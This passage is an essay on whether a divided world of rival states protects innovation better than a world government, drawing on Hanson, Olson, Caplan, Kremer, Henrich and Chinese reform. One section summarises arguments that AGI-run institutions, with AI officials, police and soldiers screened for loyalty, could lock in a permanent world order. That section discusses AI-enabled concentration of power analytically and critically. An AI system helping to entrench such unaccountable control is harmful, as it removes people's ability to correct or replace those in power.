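In the model, a single permissive state is a complete exit. That is about right for some technologies. Making a baby from a gene-edited embryo takes a laboratory, some specialists and parents willing to travel. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that it is illegal in the United States, and Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026) counts seventy countries whose laws rule it out. Preventive, a San Francisco company in the field, might need only one country that allows it. A reporter told KQED that the company was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal.

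Separate decisions protect a technology less if it is profitable only in a large market. Matthew Boulton, for example, would not build engines for only three counties. If investors need ten of the fifty states to allow a technology, then with *p* = 0.9 it fails more than 97 per cent of the time. A country that controls an indispensable material or machine can also block a technology everywhere by refusing to let anyone use that input for it. With one country in that position, the chance that the technology goes ahead anywhere falls from over 99 per cent to 10 per cent, which is the chance that the controlling country allows it.

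Many states also lack the means to develop a technology. If only eight of the fifty have the necessary laboratories and engineers, the chance that all eight ban the useful technology is 43 per cent. The chance that at least one state adopts the harmful technology also falls, from 39 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Great powers can further reduce the number of independent decisions. Uruguay's legalisation of cannabis shows how, although it involved a new policy rather than a new technology. In 2013 Uruguay became the first country to regulate the drug's production, distribution and sale. Barry (2023), in *'We never thought this would be considered drug trafficking'*, interviewed 43 people with knowledge of the policy, including officials, lawyers and people in the industry. Most had expected trouble from the United Nations drug treaties, and the treaties' monitoring board did object, but it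 had little power to stop Uruguay. Foreign banks had more power. Pharmacies began selling cannabis in July 2017, and within weeks Uruguayan banks were threatening to close their accounts, because American and other foreign banks would otherwise cut off the Uruguayan banks under money-laundering rules such as the US Patriot Act. The head of the state bank said that serving the pharmacies would leave it "financially isolated", as Medical Xpress reported in *Bank boycott snuffs Uruguay's legal marijuana sales* (2017). Uruguay had made its own decision, but its ability to carry it out depended heavily on foreign banks and regulators.

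The same pressure can prevent disasters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, doubts that a single city would begin cooling the planet against everyone else's wishes, though many could afford to. He expects long negotiations that end with the powerful in grudging agreement and the weaker objectors overruled. He thinks institutions already limit the curse in most areas. A chemist, for example, should send a promising drug molecule on for further testing despite a doubtful result, because later trials are designed to catch the dangers, and a market gains from entrepreneurs who try ideas most people think worthless. In his view, the curse matters where these protections are missing, as with rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies.

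### Which mistakes are harder to undo

How far harm spreads matters as much as how likely it is. The 39 per cent risk in the table is less serious if a harmful technology hurts only the state that adopts it. That state's people suffer, but the other forty-nine states can learn from the damage without being harmed and keep their bans. If the harm crosses borders, as an escaped virus would, those states suffer too, even if they kept their bans.

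Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out the trade-off for two reviewers who judge projects imperfectly. In what they call a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a project alone. In a hierarchy, both must approve it. The polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones. Let *a* be the share of projects that are good, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a bad one, and let a reviewer approve good projects with probability *g* and bad ones with probability *b*. The polyarchy does better when

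*a*·*G*·*g*(1 − *g*) > (1 − *a*)·*L*·*b*(1 − *b*)

A system that accepts a project when either reviewer approves differs from a hierarchy that requires both approvals only when the reviewers disagree. It does better than the hierarchy if the projects they disagree about are worth doing on average. Sah and Stiglitz add that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one organisation's decision affects what others can produce.

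Suppose useful and harmful technologies are equally common, and each government bans a useful one with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.99. Moving from one authority to fifty independent states raises the chance that a useful technology goes ahead somewhere from 10 per cent to over 99 per cent, and the chance that a harmful one does from 1 per cent to 39 per cent. Division is then better as long as the harm from a harmful technology is less than about 2.3 times the benefit from a useful one.

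Whether the exit option helps depends on the size of those gains and losses, which depends heavily on how long each mistake lasts. A mistaken ban that ends after a few decades deprives the world of only those decades of benefit, while a permanent one deprives it of everything the technology would have brought. A mistaken permission can also be temporary if governments can withdraw the product and the damage heals, but nobody has been able to remove Austin's rabbits from Australia. The exit option is therefore most valuable where a wrongful ban would do great harm and be hard to lift, while a wrongful permission could be reversed. It is dangerous where one state's mistake could do lasting harm to all the others.

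## How a world government might stagnate and whether that could be permanent

A world government could stagnate without deciding to stop innovation. Its laws might become too tangled to amend, or organised groups might block whatever threatened their interests. Voters who disliked the result would have no other country to move to or to compare with their own. A tyranny might also take over, with no freer country left to undermine it. Any of these could keep a society stuck for a long time, but most would also weaken the government, so they are not enough on their own to make stagnation permanent.

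### Laws that become harder to change

The economist Robin Hanson calls his version of the worry "rot". In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he begins with large computer programs. Programmers add features and adapt the program to new machines, usually without an overall plan, and each addition ties together parts that used to be separate, so changing one part means changing others. As changes become more expensive, the owners make fewer of them, and in the end they nearly always discard the program and write a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems rot in the same way, and he asks whether global governance will too.

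The work of checking rules for conflicts might grow faster than the number of rules. If any two rules can conflict, a code of 10 rules has 45 pairs to check and a code of 100 has 4,950. If those 100 rules fall into ten groups of ten that cannot affect one another, only 450 pairs remain. Hanson asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot, but leaves the question open.

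The software analogy is weakest at the last step. The owner of a rotten program can write or buy another while the old one still runs, but a world government has no outside supplier. People can, however, reorganise a legal system from within. Hanson's example is the Roman emperor Justinian, who had the empire's law restructured and simplified in the sixth century. That reform required an autocrat, and the code's later spread across Europe, in Napoleon's adaptation, depended on conquest.

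Evidence about firms supports the argument less than it seems to. According to the studies Hanson cites, older firms grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to disappear in a given year. Slow growth may only mean that a firm has filled its market. His comparison with whole industries is more relevant, because innovation falls sharply when very few firms dominate. Yet the two papers he cites for this concern an "inverted U", a pattern in which innovation is highest at moderate levels of competition and lower at both extremes. If states behave like firms, merging two hundred of them into one would be harmful, but merging them into twenty might not be.

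Hanson also cites the rise and fall of empires. This may be evidence of rot, but when an empire falls, something else can take its place.

### Interest groups that accumulate

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson gave a different reason for expecting stable societies to slow down. Lobbies form slowly because organising one takes time and money, and people who contribute nothing still share in what it wins. Once formed, they seldom dissolve, so a society that stays peaceful for a long time accumulates them. They seek tariffs, licences and limits on who may enter a trade. Like the threatened groups behind Cardwell's Law, they resist new technology or insist on lengthy bargaining before accepting it.

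Olson's argument does not require the lobbies to be unusually greedy. If a group's members earn 1 per cent of a country's income, they bear roughly 1 per cent of any general loss. They therefore gain from a favour worth £1 million to them even if it costs the country nearly £100 million. A group earning half the country's income would gain from the same favour only if it cost the country less than £2 million.

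His best-known evidence is that West Germany and Japan grew much faster than Britain after 1945. Britain's lobbies had survived the war, while dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of those in West Germany and Japan. But the two defeated countries were also rebuilding from ruins and borrowing technology from richer countries, which could also explain their faster growth. Later statistical tests of the theory have given mixed results.

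Under a world government, no foreign army could destroy the lobbies and no foreign producer could undercut them. But Olson also argued that joining small jurisdictions into larger ones can break lobbies up, because a guild that controls one town's market loses that control when goods arrive freely from other towns. A new world government might therefore begin with a burst of growth. Stagnation would become a danger later, as groups organised on a world scale. That would be difficult for scattered groups with millions of members but not for an industry of five global firms.

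### Nowhere to move

Ilya Somin, a law professor, favours open borders and opposes world government because he wants people to be able to choose their government by moving to another country, which he calls foot voting. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that foot voting is often a better way to choose than the ballot box. Most voters have little reason to study policy because one vote almost never decides an election, whereas a family choosing where to live has a strong reason to research its options because it will get the one it picks.

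A world government would also not face the competition for taxpayers that Eric Jones described. Voters would be the remaining check on it, and Somin expects them to understand global policy even less well than they now understand national policy. Bad policy could then last because few people would recognise it, and those who did would have no other government to move to.

Somin concedes that a world government might remove the border controls that now stop people from moving. An engineer who cannot get a visa today might then be able to choose between provinces. He doubts this would happen, because many governments restrict movement inside their own territory, and he thinks federal limits on central power tend to give way in a crisis. Still, the concession narrows his argument, because many people have little ability to move between countries today.

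He also fears that a democratic world government would turn into a dictatorship. He writes that a risk of 1 per cent a year would add up to 37 per cent over a century, but 37 per cent is the chance that the democracy survives, since 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37. The chance that it falls is 63 per cent, which strengthens his point. However, the 1 per cent is only an illustration, and a rich, long-established democracy might face a much smaller risk.

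### Tyranny without rivals

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan considers what happens after such a fall. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human behaviour and turn ordinary selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. Such regimes could have stayed in power with a small fraction of their brutality.

The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. In an Econlib (2005) post about the chapter, Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck. To survive, such a regime needs new leaders as committed as the old ones, so it has to protect them from foreign ideas. But a country that shuts out foreign ideas falls dangerously behind its rivals, so it must let some of its future leaders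 see how others live, as Gorbachev did on his travels in Western Europe. Some of them then lose faith. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could keep all its future leaders in ignorance.

Caplan has since described how such regimes might soften even without foreign influence. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, he writes that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, but that stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. If that is right, a totalitarian world state would probably become less cruel on its own, but it might not become more inventive, because cautious officials may still refuse to permit anything new.

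At Econlib, he quotes his estimate of a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. This is a personal degree of belief, not a result from a model or historical frequencies, and he acknowledges the "guesswork" in it. His estimate depends heavily on unification. In the chapter, he puts the probability at 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and 0.1 per cent if it does not fall at all.

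*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives Caplan's figure as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and describes the true risk as much lower, because most long-lasting tyrannies would eventually end. But Caplan's estimate would also include a regime that lasted 1,200 years and then collapsed. It doesn't cover technology either, so it is not an estimate of the chance of permanent stagnation.

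Hanson's more recent worry is a highly competent world government. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that a world government of any existing kind "probably wouldn't last long", because such governments become less competent and less accountable as they grow. He thinks this might change under futarchy, his proposal for people to vote on goals and betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible and please its residents might be very effective at preventing rivals from arising, even as its culture drifted and its population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

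Robin Hanson's *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the reasoning behind this more clearly. Governments used to be too clumsy to run most of life, so competition ran it instead and weeded out habits that did not work. A competent government can do without that competition, and its society then declines faster if it has chosen bad goals and recovers if it has chosen good ones. Hanson expects differences between places to be useful in the long run, but a single world government would remove them, and the outcome would depend on one choice of goals.

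A world government that can hardly amend its own laws would probably also be bad at stopping secession, so it might not last. A competent one could last, but it would not have to stagnate.

### Whether old states break up

If states weaken with age, a stagnant world state might eventually break up into several states, which would bring back rivalry and exit without anyone planning it. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of ageing using survival analysis, a method for studying deaths in living things and failures in machines. It estimates the hazard, which here is the chance that a state of a given age will end in the next year. If states do not age, the hazard is the same in year 1 as in year 100.

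The team compared this "ageless" pattern with the lifespans in two databases. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), one covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and the other, Seshat, covers 291 political units. In both, a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries after its foundation and then stayed roughly constant. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk for states may level off partly because the fragile ones have already gone by then. A few states have lasted for millennia.

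Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including environmental damage, inequality and growing complexity. Growing complexity resembles the rot Hanson describes, and he has added the study to his post. But the study shows only that the hazard rises, not why.

Other studies disagree about how a state's risk of ending changes with age. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes an earlier analysis of 42 empires by Samuel Arbesman, in which an empire was as likely to end at 20 years as at 200. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African regimes, found that in some countries the risk was high at first, then fell, and later rose again, while other countries followed different patterns. Young states in the premodern data seemed to have an advantage that these young regimes lacked.

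The larger difficulty is how the data define the end of a state. Luke Kemp, who compiled the database of 324 states with a colleague and took part in the study, explains that an end can be a total collapse, Rome's change from republic to empire, or a new dynasty in China. A world state could go through many changes of regime or dynasty without giving anyone a border to cross. CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, describes a stricter version of the data in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. That version includes conquest by foreigners, which could not happen to a world state. Neither version isolates how often large states break up from within, which is the relevant number for a unified world.

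*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of premodern states in the Old World. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapsed from within, and neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals capable of invading them, but they all collapsed from within and did not last correspondingly longer. In this model, then, a lack of enemies does not prevent collapse. But the model assumes that farming populations grow until there are too few elite positions for those who want them, and that this leads to crisis. A modern world state with a stable population might avoid that kind of crisis.

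Large states have broken up often enough that we should expect a world state of an ordinary kind to break up eventually, though how long that would take is very uncertain. Some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves, according to the University of Exeter's account of the ageing study. A stagnant world state that reinvented itself might stop being stagnant.

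### What permanence requires

Even a low hazard ends a state if it continues for long enough. If *h*(*u*) is the hazard at age *u*, the probability that a regime is still in place at age *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *h*(*u*) d*u*)

If the hazard settles at any constant level above zero, as it did in the premodern data, this probability shrinks towards zero over time. A regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard keeps falling fast enough that the total over all future time is finite. The table shows how hard it is to last even for shorter periods.

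| Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% |

A world order could reach the lower rows only if it prevented secession almost perfectly. Its provinces would have to lack either the means or the wish to leave, and its soldiers, who come from those provinces, would have to stay loyal. Space colonies would have to be impossible or stay under its control.

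It would also have to survive every change of leader. *Political science meets physical science* reports research by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who found that autocracies born in revolution last unusually long because they eliminate rival elites and leave the public unable to organise. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that the threat of popular revolt disciplines dictators in general much less than the economist Ludwig von Mises believed. Established democracies are also stable, but their policies change. The long-lived modern regimes in either group have lasted for decades or a couple of centuries, far less than the periods in the table.

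Even without a struggle over succession, the people in charge might gradually come to want different things. Officials may follow the same constitution for five hundred years and end up reading it in ways its founders would have hated. This value drift is slow, but a permanent order has to stop it completely.

Finally, to last, a stagnant world state would have to withstand volcanic eruptions, epidemics and the exhaustion of its resources without inventing new defences. But such a shock might not restart progress. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, calls a bad period a "dark age" if humanity still has all its chances of success when it is over. If the survivors are much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover, he counts the period as an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone could have escaped from it. By that standard, a stagnant world state could do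 permanent damage without lasting for millions of years.

### Institutions run by advanced AI

Human institutions have never come close to the lower rows of the table. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could. By AGI they mean, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. They argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

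Their argument begins with digital storage. A written constitution survives as text, but the people who understood its purpose die, and their successors reinterpret it. Computers can copy digital information and correct errors in it, so that it hardly ever changes. If a mind is digital, the institution can store the mind itself and consult it whenever the meaning of a rule is in doubt. AI systems could then do the work of officials, police and soldiers. They would not grow old, which deals with succession, and the institution could screen them for loyalty in ways that no government can screen people, which deals with mutiny. To prevent drift, it could compare copies with one another or restore a system to an earlier state. Backups in many places would protect against local disasters.

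The institution would also need to begin with enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger. Such power might arise if AGI radically concentrated the world economy and broke democratic institutions, which Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats as a tail risk (unlikely but extreme). According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, whoever holds power at the start could keep it indefinitely if defence becomes much easier than attack, as it might between distant star systems.

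One objection, which the paper allows for, is that nobody knows how to give an AI system a chosen set of values and keep them fixed. If a system's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, it could learn new facts without its goals changing. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if the values of AI systems are too, new experiences might change them. Restoring old copies would help, but it would also erase what the systems had learned, perhaps including what they needed to recognise a new threat. Less would be lost in a stagnant world, where little is new, so a society that stopped changing might be easier to lock in than one that kept growing.

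There is also reason to doubt the time periods, since nobody has observed any institution for a million years, and a danger too rare to appear in recorded history could still end one. Holden Karnofsky has made a similar argument about societies lasting billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he counts lock-in among the weakest points of his case. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that Hanson criticised him on this point. Ord adds that technology helps rebels as well as rulers, for example through encrypted messages, though he thinks the balance could well shift towards control.

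Showing that a permanent world order is feasible does not show that it is likely. Someone would have to want one, win enough power to impose it, and get the design right before anyone could interfere. Many rulers would rather keep the freedom to change their minds. Those who did fix their goals for ever might include discovery among them, and their technology would then keep advancing. Permanent stagnation requires them to lock in a goal that forbids or neglects progress. The argument for feasibility is good enough that we cannot assume every world order must eventually decay, but it gives us no sound way to estimate how probable a permanent one is.

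### A free but cautious world state

A freely elected world government that respected rights might still stagnate if it were unwilling to take risks, though much of this discussion of permanence supposes rulers who suppress opposition. People would be free to propose a new kind of reactor, but the regulator reviewing it would expect blame if it failed and little credit if it worked, and so would ask for another study. Hanson cites nuclear power as an industry in which strong regulation has already raised costs greatly and limited what the technology could do.

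Interest groups, tangled laws and poorly informed voters could all hold back a democratic world government, but Caplan's argument about shielding future leaders would hardly apply to it. Critics could publish their case, parties could campaign on it, and an ordinary election could end the stagnation without a revolution or a collapse. If each thirty-year generation had a 10 per cent chance of voting for a more adventurous policy, the cautious policy would have only about a 3 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

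That calculation treats each generation's choice as independent, but earlier choices would influence later ones. People who grow up under a restriction tend to regard it as normal, and the groups that benefit from it defend it. A comfortable population might also see nothing to escape from. Victims of tyranny have a reason to resist, but the main losers from excessive caution are people who would have benefited from inventions that nobody made, and they cannot know who they are.

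A liberal government could also make its caution permanent for a respectable reason. A safety rule gives little protection if an impatient majority can repeal it next year, so its supporters will want to make it hard to repeal. If they could entrust enforcement to AI systems like those Finnveden and colleagues describe, later voters might be unable to lift the rule even if they had better evidence.

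## How a unified world could keep innovating without outside rivals

A world government might innovate faster than today's divided world. All researchers and customers would belong to one market, and wars between states would no longer kill inventors or destroy their work. Its provinces, firms and universities might still take different approaches, in which case innovators would keep much of the exit option within a single state.

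### Ideas that everyone can use

The argument from scale starts from a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry, which means that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of human history on this property. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then make twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. If *p* is the population and *g* is research productivity per person, the level of technology *A* grows at the rate

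(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *g*·*p*

For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer, so Kremer also assumed that population rises until income per head returns to a fixed level. Population then grows as technology improves, and a population twice as large should grow at twice the rate. His figures fit this fairly well. World population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600. The pattern ended in the later twentieth century, when rising incomes lowered birth rates.

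War reduces the number of potential inventors. In the figures Kremer uses, China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million during the century of the Mongol conquests, and world population did not grow between 1600 and 1650, the years of the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. A world government that kept the peace would avoid such losses. The Mongols, however, were building the largest land empire in history, so some of these deaths resulted from unification.

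Kremer's model applies without a single government. He points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented all over the world, and that his equation holds across many countries as long as inventions eventually spread between them. Unification would therefore add only the exchange of ideas that secrecy, visa rules and trade barriers now prevent. It could also change *g*, research productivity per person, which Kremer says depends on economic and political institutions. The fragmentation thesis is largely a claim that political division raises *g*. If unification increased the number of people effectively sharing ideas by a quarter, a fall of a fifth in *g* would cancel the gain.

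World government would do less harm to innovation in a variant of the model that Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones. In it, existing technology helps researchers less and less as it accumulates, so long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows and not on research productivity, *g*. Halving *g* would leave the long-run growth rate unchanged, but technology would reach each level about 70 years later if population grew by 1 per cent a year. But this result requires *g* to stay above zero, and in a field banned everywhere it would be zero. It also requires a growing population, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s.

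### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions that rising seas separated when the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC. If larger populations invent faster, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans renewed contact after 1492, and they did. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

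| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

If technology had been unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order. But larger regions may have had other advantages, such as more wild plants and animals suitable for farming. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas.

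Tasmania is the most disputed case, because its people seem to have lost technology as well as failed to gain it. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) lists what they had apparently lost or never developed by the time Europeans arrived, including bone tools, fitted winter clothing, fish hooks, nets and boomerangs. Their toolkit had about 24 items. At one site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago they left one for every fifteen, and later they left none.

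Henrich explains such losses by the way skills pass between generations. In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The change in average skill is

Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

α is how far learners typically fall short, β is how much their results vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. A larger *N* makes an exceptional learner more likely. Skill improves only if *N* is greater than *e*<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>. If α is five times β, as it might be for an easy skill, 84 learners are enough. If α is eight times β, it takes nearly 1,700. Henrich puts the pool of learners for a typical skill in Tasmania at around 800, which would be enough to preserve the easier skill but not the harder one.

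Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history behind it. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder. The model's result also depends on whom people copy. Henrich shows that his threshold stays the same if learners usually copy their parents but sometimes copy the best person available. Vaesen and colleagues reply that people in small societies may learn only from their parents, or from their parents and then from others more or less at random, in which case population size has no reliable effect. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside other influences on the complexity of a society's tools or culture,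 they say two found the expected link.

Those eight tests also have a weakness, because a census does not show how many outsiders people learn from. But the objection about the bone points is strong, and Tasmania provides little evidence either way.

### Size, contact and rivalry

These island cases do not separate the effects of size, contact and rivalry well, but they are better evidence about contact than about the other two. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people living 50 kilometres off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. Henrich cites a comparison of 23 foraging peoples in which the Tiwi tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder place, stayed in touch with larger groups to their north and made bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps with seven tools. Ancient Britain fell behind the Continent after the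 sea cut it off around 5500 BC, and caught up partly because immigrants brought farming and later metalworking.

The Old World had both the most people and the most competing states, so this evidence cannot separate the effect of rivalry from that of population size. Tasmania had several separate societies, and that division did not protect whatever skills it lost. This fits Mokyr's view that division does little good without a large shared market for ideas.

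With billions of people in contact, a unified world would not be short of learners, as Tasmania may have been, but it might be too closely connected to keep exploring new ideas. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* reports simulations of people who combine discoveries. Larger populations needed about 40 per cent less time to reach a new combination, but networks in which everyone was connected to everyone else were 65 per cent slower than looser networks of the same size. When everyone hears about a discovery at once, people settle on the first good solution and stop exploring others. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports a similar pattern among real players of the board game. After the Second World War, they used the widest variety of openings when they belonged to many small communities, and the variety shrank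 as those communities merged.

Having more people to learn from can even hinder progress. In an experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, when participants could study one predecessor's paper plane, the planes flew further over successive generations. When they could study two or four, the planes did not improve, perhaps because participants had too much to remember. But modern research is very different from building paper planes, and a laboratory can divide the reading among its staff.

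Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues argue in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain* that size, connection and diversity can each help or harm innovation. Large societies make coordination easier by dividing into departments, firms and regional governments. This evidence suggests that the best arrangement is many partly separate groups that regularly exchange ideas. Independent states are one way to provide such groups, and a world government could try to provide them too.

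### Competition that a government allows

Competition between firms and universities already gives people many chances to leave one employer for another within a single country. In 1957, eight engineers who could not work with William Shockley left his semiconductor company in California and founded Fairchild Semiconductor nearby. But all the firms in a country are subject to the same laws, so changing employers doesn't help someone whose work is banned.

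A government can also run rival projects itself. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, pursued plutonium and several ways of separating uranium isotopes at once because nobody knew which would work. Such duplication looks wasteful to a government that expects one method to succeed, so a world government keen to avoid it might drop the alternatives too soon. The Americans also believed they were in a race with Germany, which explains much of their willingness to fund all these methods.

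Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, separates competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections or a market, from competition that nobody chose. A world government could end unchosen competition and still keep elections and markets. Unchosen competition can also destroy variety. Farming societies supported more people and gradually displaced hunter-gatherers over most of the world, although early farmers were worse fed and more often ill. A world government could protect a society that would otherwise be displaced, so a unified world might contain more ways of life than a world of rival states.

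The economist and political scientist Barry Weingast gave the best-known account of how a federation can discipline its own parts. In a 1995 article on what he called market-preserving federalism, he set out five conditions:

- There are at least two levels of government, each with its own defined powers.
- The lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating the economy.
- They cannot put up barriers to trade with one another.
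- They face a hard budget constraint, so nobody bails them out when they overspend.
- The centre cannot change this division of powers on its own.

If a province bans a new machine, firms that want to use it can move to a neighboring one. The province then loses their taxes, and no bailout makes up the loss. Because trade is free, the firms can still sell in the province they left and undercut the producers the ban was meant to protect. Weingast's examples include eighteenth-century England, where many new industries grew in places whose local authorities did not enforce the old restrictions on trades.

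Provinces can overtake one another without armies, and a successful province can serve as a model for the rest. Somin's "foot voters", who choose a government by moving, could still move between provinces. Only foreign intervention would disappear completely, and few people would regret its loss.

### How a village experiment became Chinese policy

Reform-era China is the standard example of local experiment under a single ruling party. In late 1978, eighteen households in Xiaogang, a poor village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide their collective's land. Each family would deliver its share of the state's quota and keep the rest of its harvest. This violated national policy, and the families promised to raise the children of anyone who went to prison for it. The next harvest was much larger, though official accounts may exaggerate the increase.

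Wan Li, the province's party leader, protected such experiments instead of punishing them. Deng Xiaoping supported them in 1980, and the central leadership endorsed household farming in 1982. Within two years, nearly every village had adopted it. The economist Justin Yifu Lin later attributed about half of the growth in China's crop output between 1978 and 1984 to the switch to household farming.

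Anhui had already allowed a form of household farming in 1961, after the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. It spread widely across the province until Mao Zedong ended it in 1962, and the provincial leader who had allowed it lost his post. Families in Anhui tried the same idea again in 1978. The difference was in Beijing, where Mao had died and his successors were divided over what to do next. Two critics of the decentralisation story, Hongbin Cai and Daniel Treisman, argued in 2006 that competition between factions in the central leadership did more for reform than provincial autonomy did.

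China could also learn from and trade with economies it didn't govern. Deng visited Japan and Singapore in late 1978 and saw how far ahead they were. Household farming needed no foreign model, since Chinese families had farmed that way for centuries, but other experiments did. Shenzhen, which became a special economic zone in 1980 with its own rules for foreign investors, borders Hong Kong and grew largely on capital and customers from there. A world government could create as many zones as it liked, but none could draw on a place like Hong Kong outside that government's jurisdiction.

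Official experiments can also mislead the government that runs them. In a 2021 study of more than 600 Chinese policy trials, Shaoda Wang and David Yang found that most took place in unusually prosperous areas and that local politicians made a special effort during the trials. The policies then tended to do less well when the rest of the country adopted them. A farmer who breaks a rule because he is hungry has no such reason to make his experiment look better than it is.

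### What could bind the centre

A central government that can permit variety can usually withdraw its permission, as Mao did in Anhui. China failed Weingast's fifth condition again in 1994, when the central government raised its share of revenue from 22 to 56 per cent in one year through a tax reform.

If a centre must approve every technology used in fifty provinces, a useful technology's chance of going ahead falls to about 10 per cent, as it did in the earlier model when one country had an indispensable material. If the centre can intervene in only one field in ten, the chance is about 91 per cent. Innovation therefore depends almost entirely on keeping the list of those fields short, and a government free to lengthen the list will be tempted to do so.

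A constitution can have a court protect the provinces' powers, but the central government often appoints the judges. Provinces are harder to override when they control the people who enforce the law. Colorado and Washington legalised recreational cannabis in 2012, and shops opened there even though American federal law still banned the drug. The Supreme Court had held that the federal government could not order state officers to enforce federal law, and there were far too few federal agents to enforce the ban alone.

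Regions would have more independence if they controlled their own armed forces and revenue, as the Japanese domains that overthrew the shogun did. Armed force is central to the republican security theory that the political scientist Daniel Deudney sets out in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that free people are threatened both by anarchy, in which nothing restrains armed groups from attacking each other, and by hierarchy, in which nothing restrains the ruler. Reducing one danger can increase the other. The republican answer is to have the parties restrain one another without giving one ruler complete power. His main example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War, when the federal army was small and the states had their own militias.

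Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made anarchy between states too dangerous to continue, but he does not propose a world state. He wants nuclear powers to bind one another through arms control so deep that none of them can use the weapons quickly, without handing the weapons to a central government. Such a union would have little power over research in other fields. It is probably the best design for preserving the exit option while removing the worst danger, but it suits weapons that require rare materials and large plants. If a dangerous technology required only ordinary laboratory equipment, inspectors would have to enter ordinary laboratories everywhere, which would give the union more power over research.

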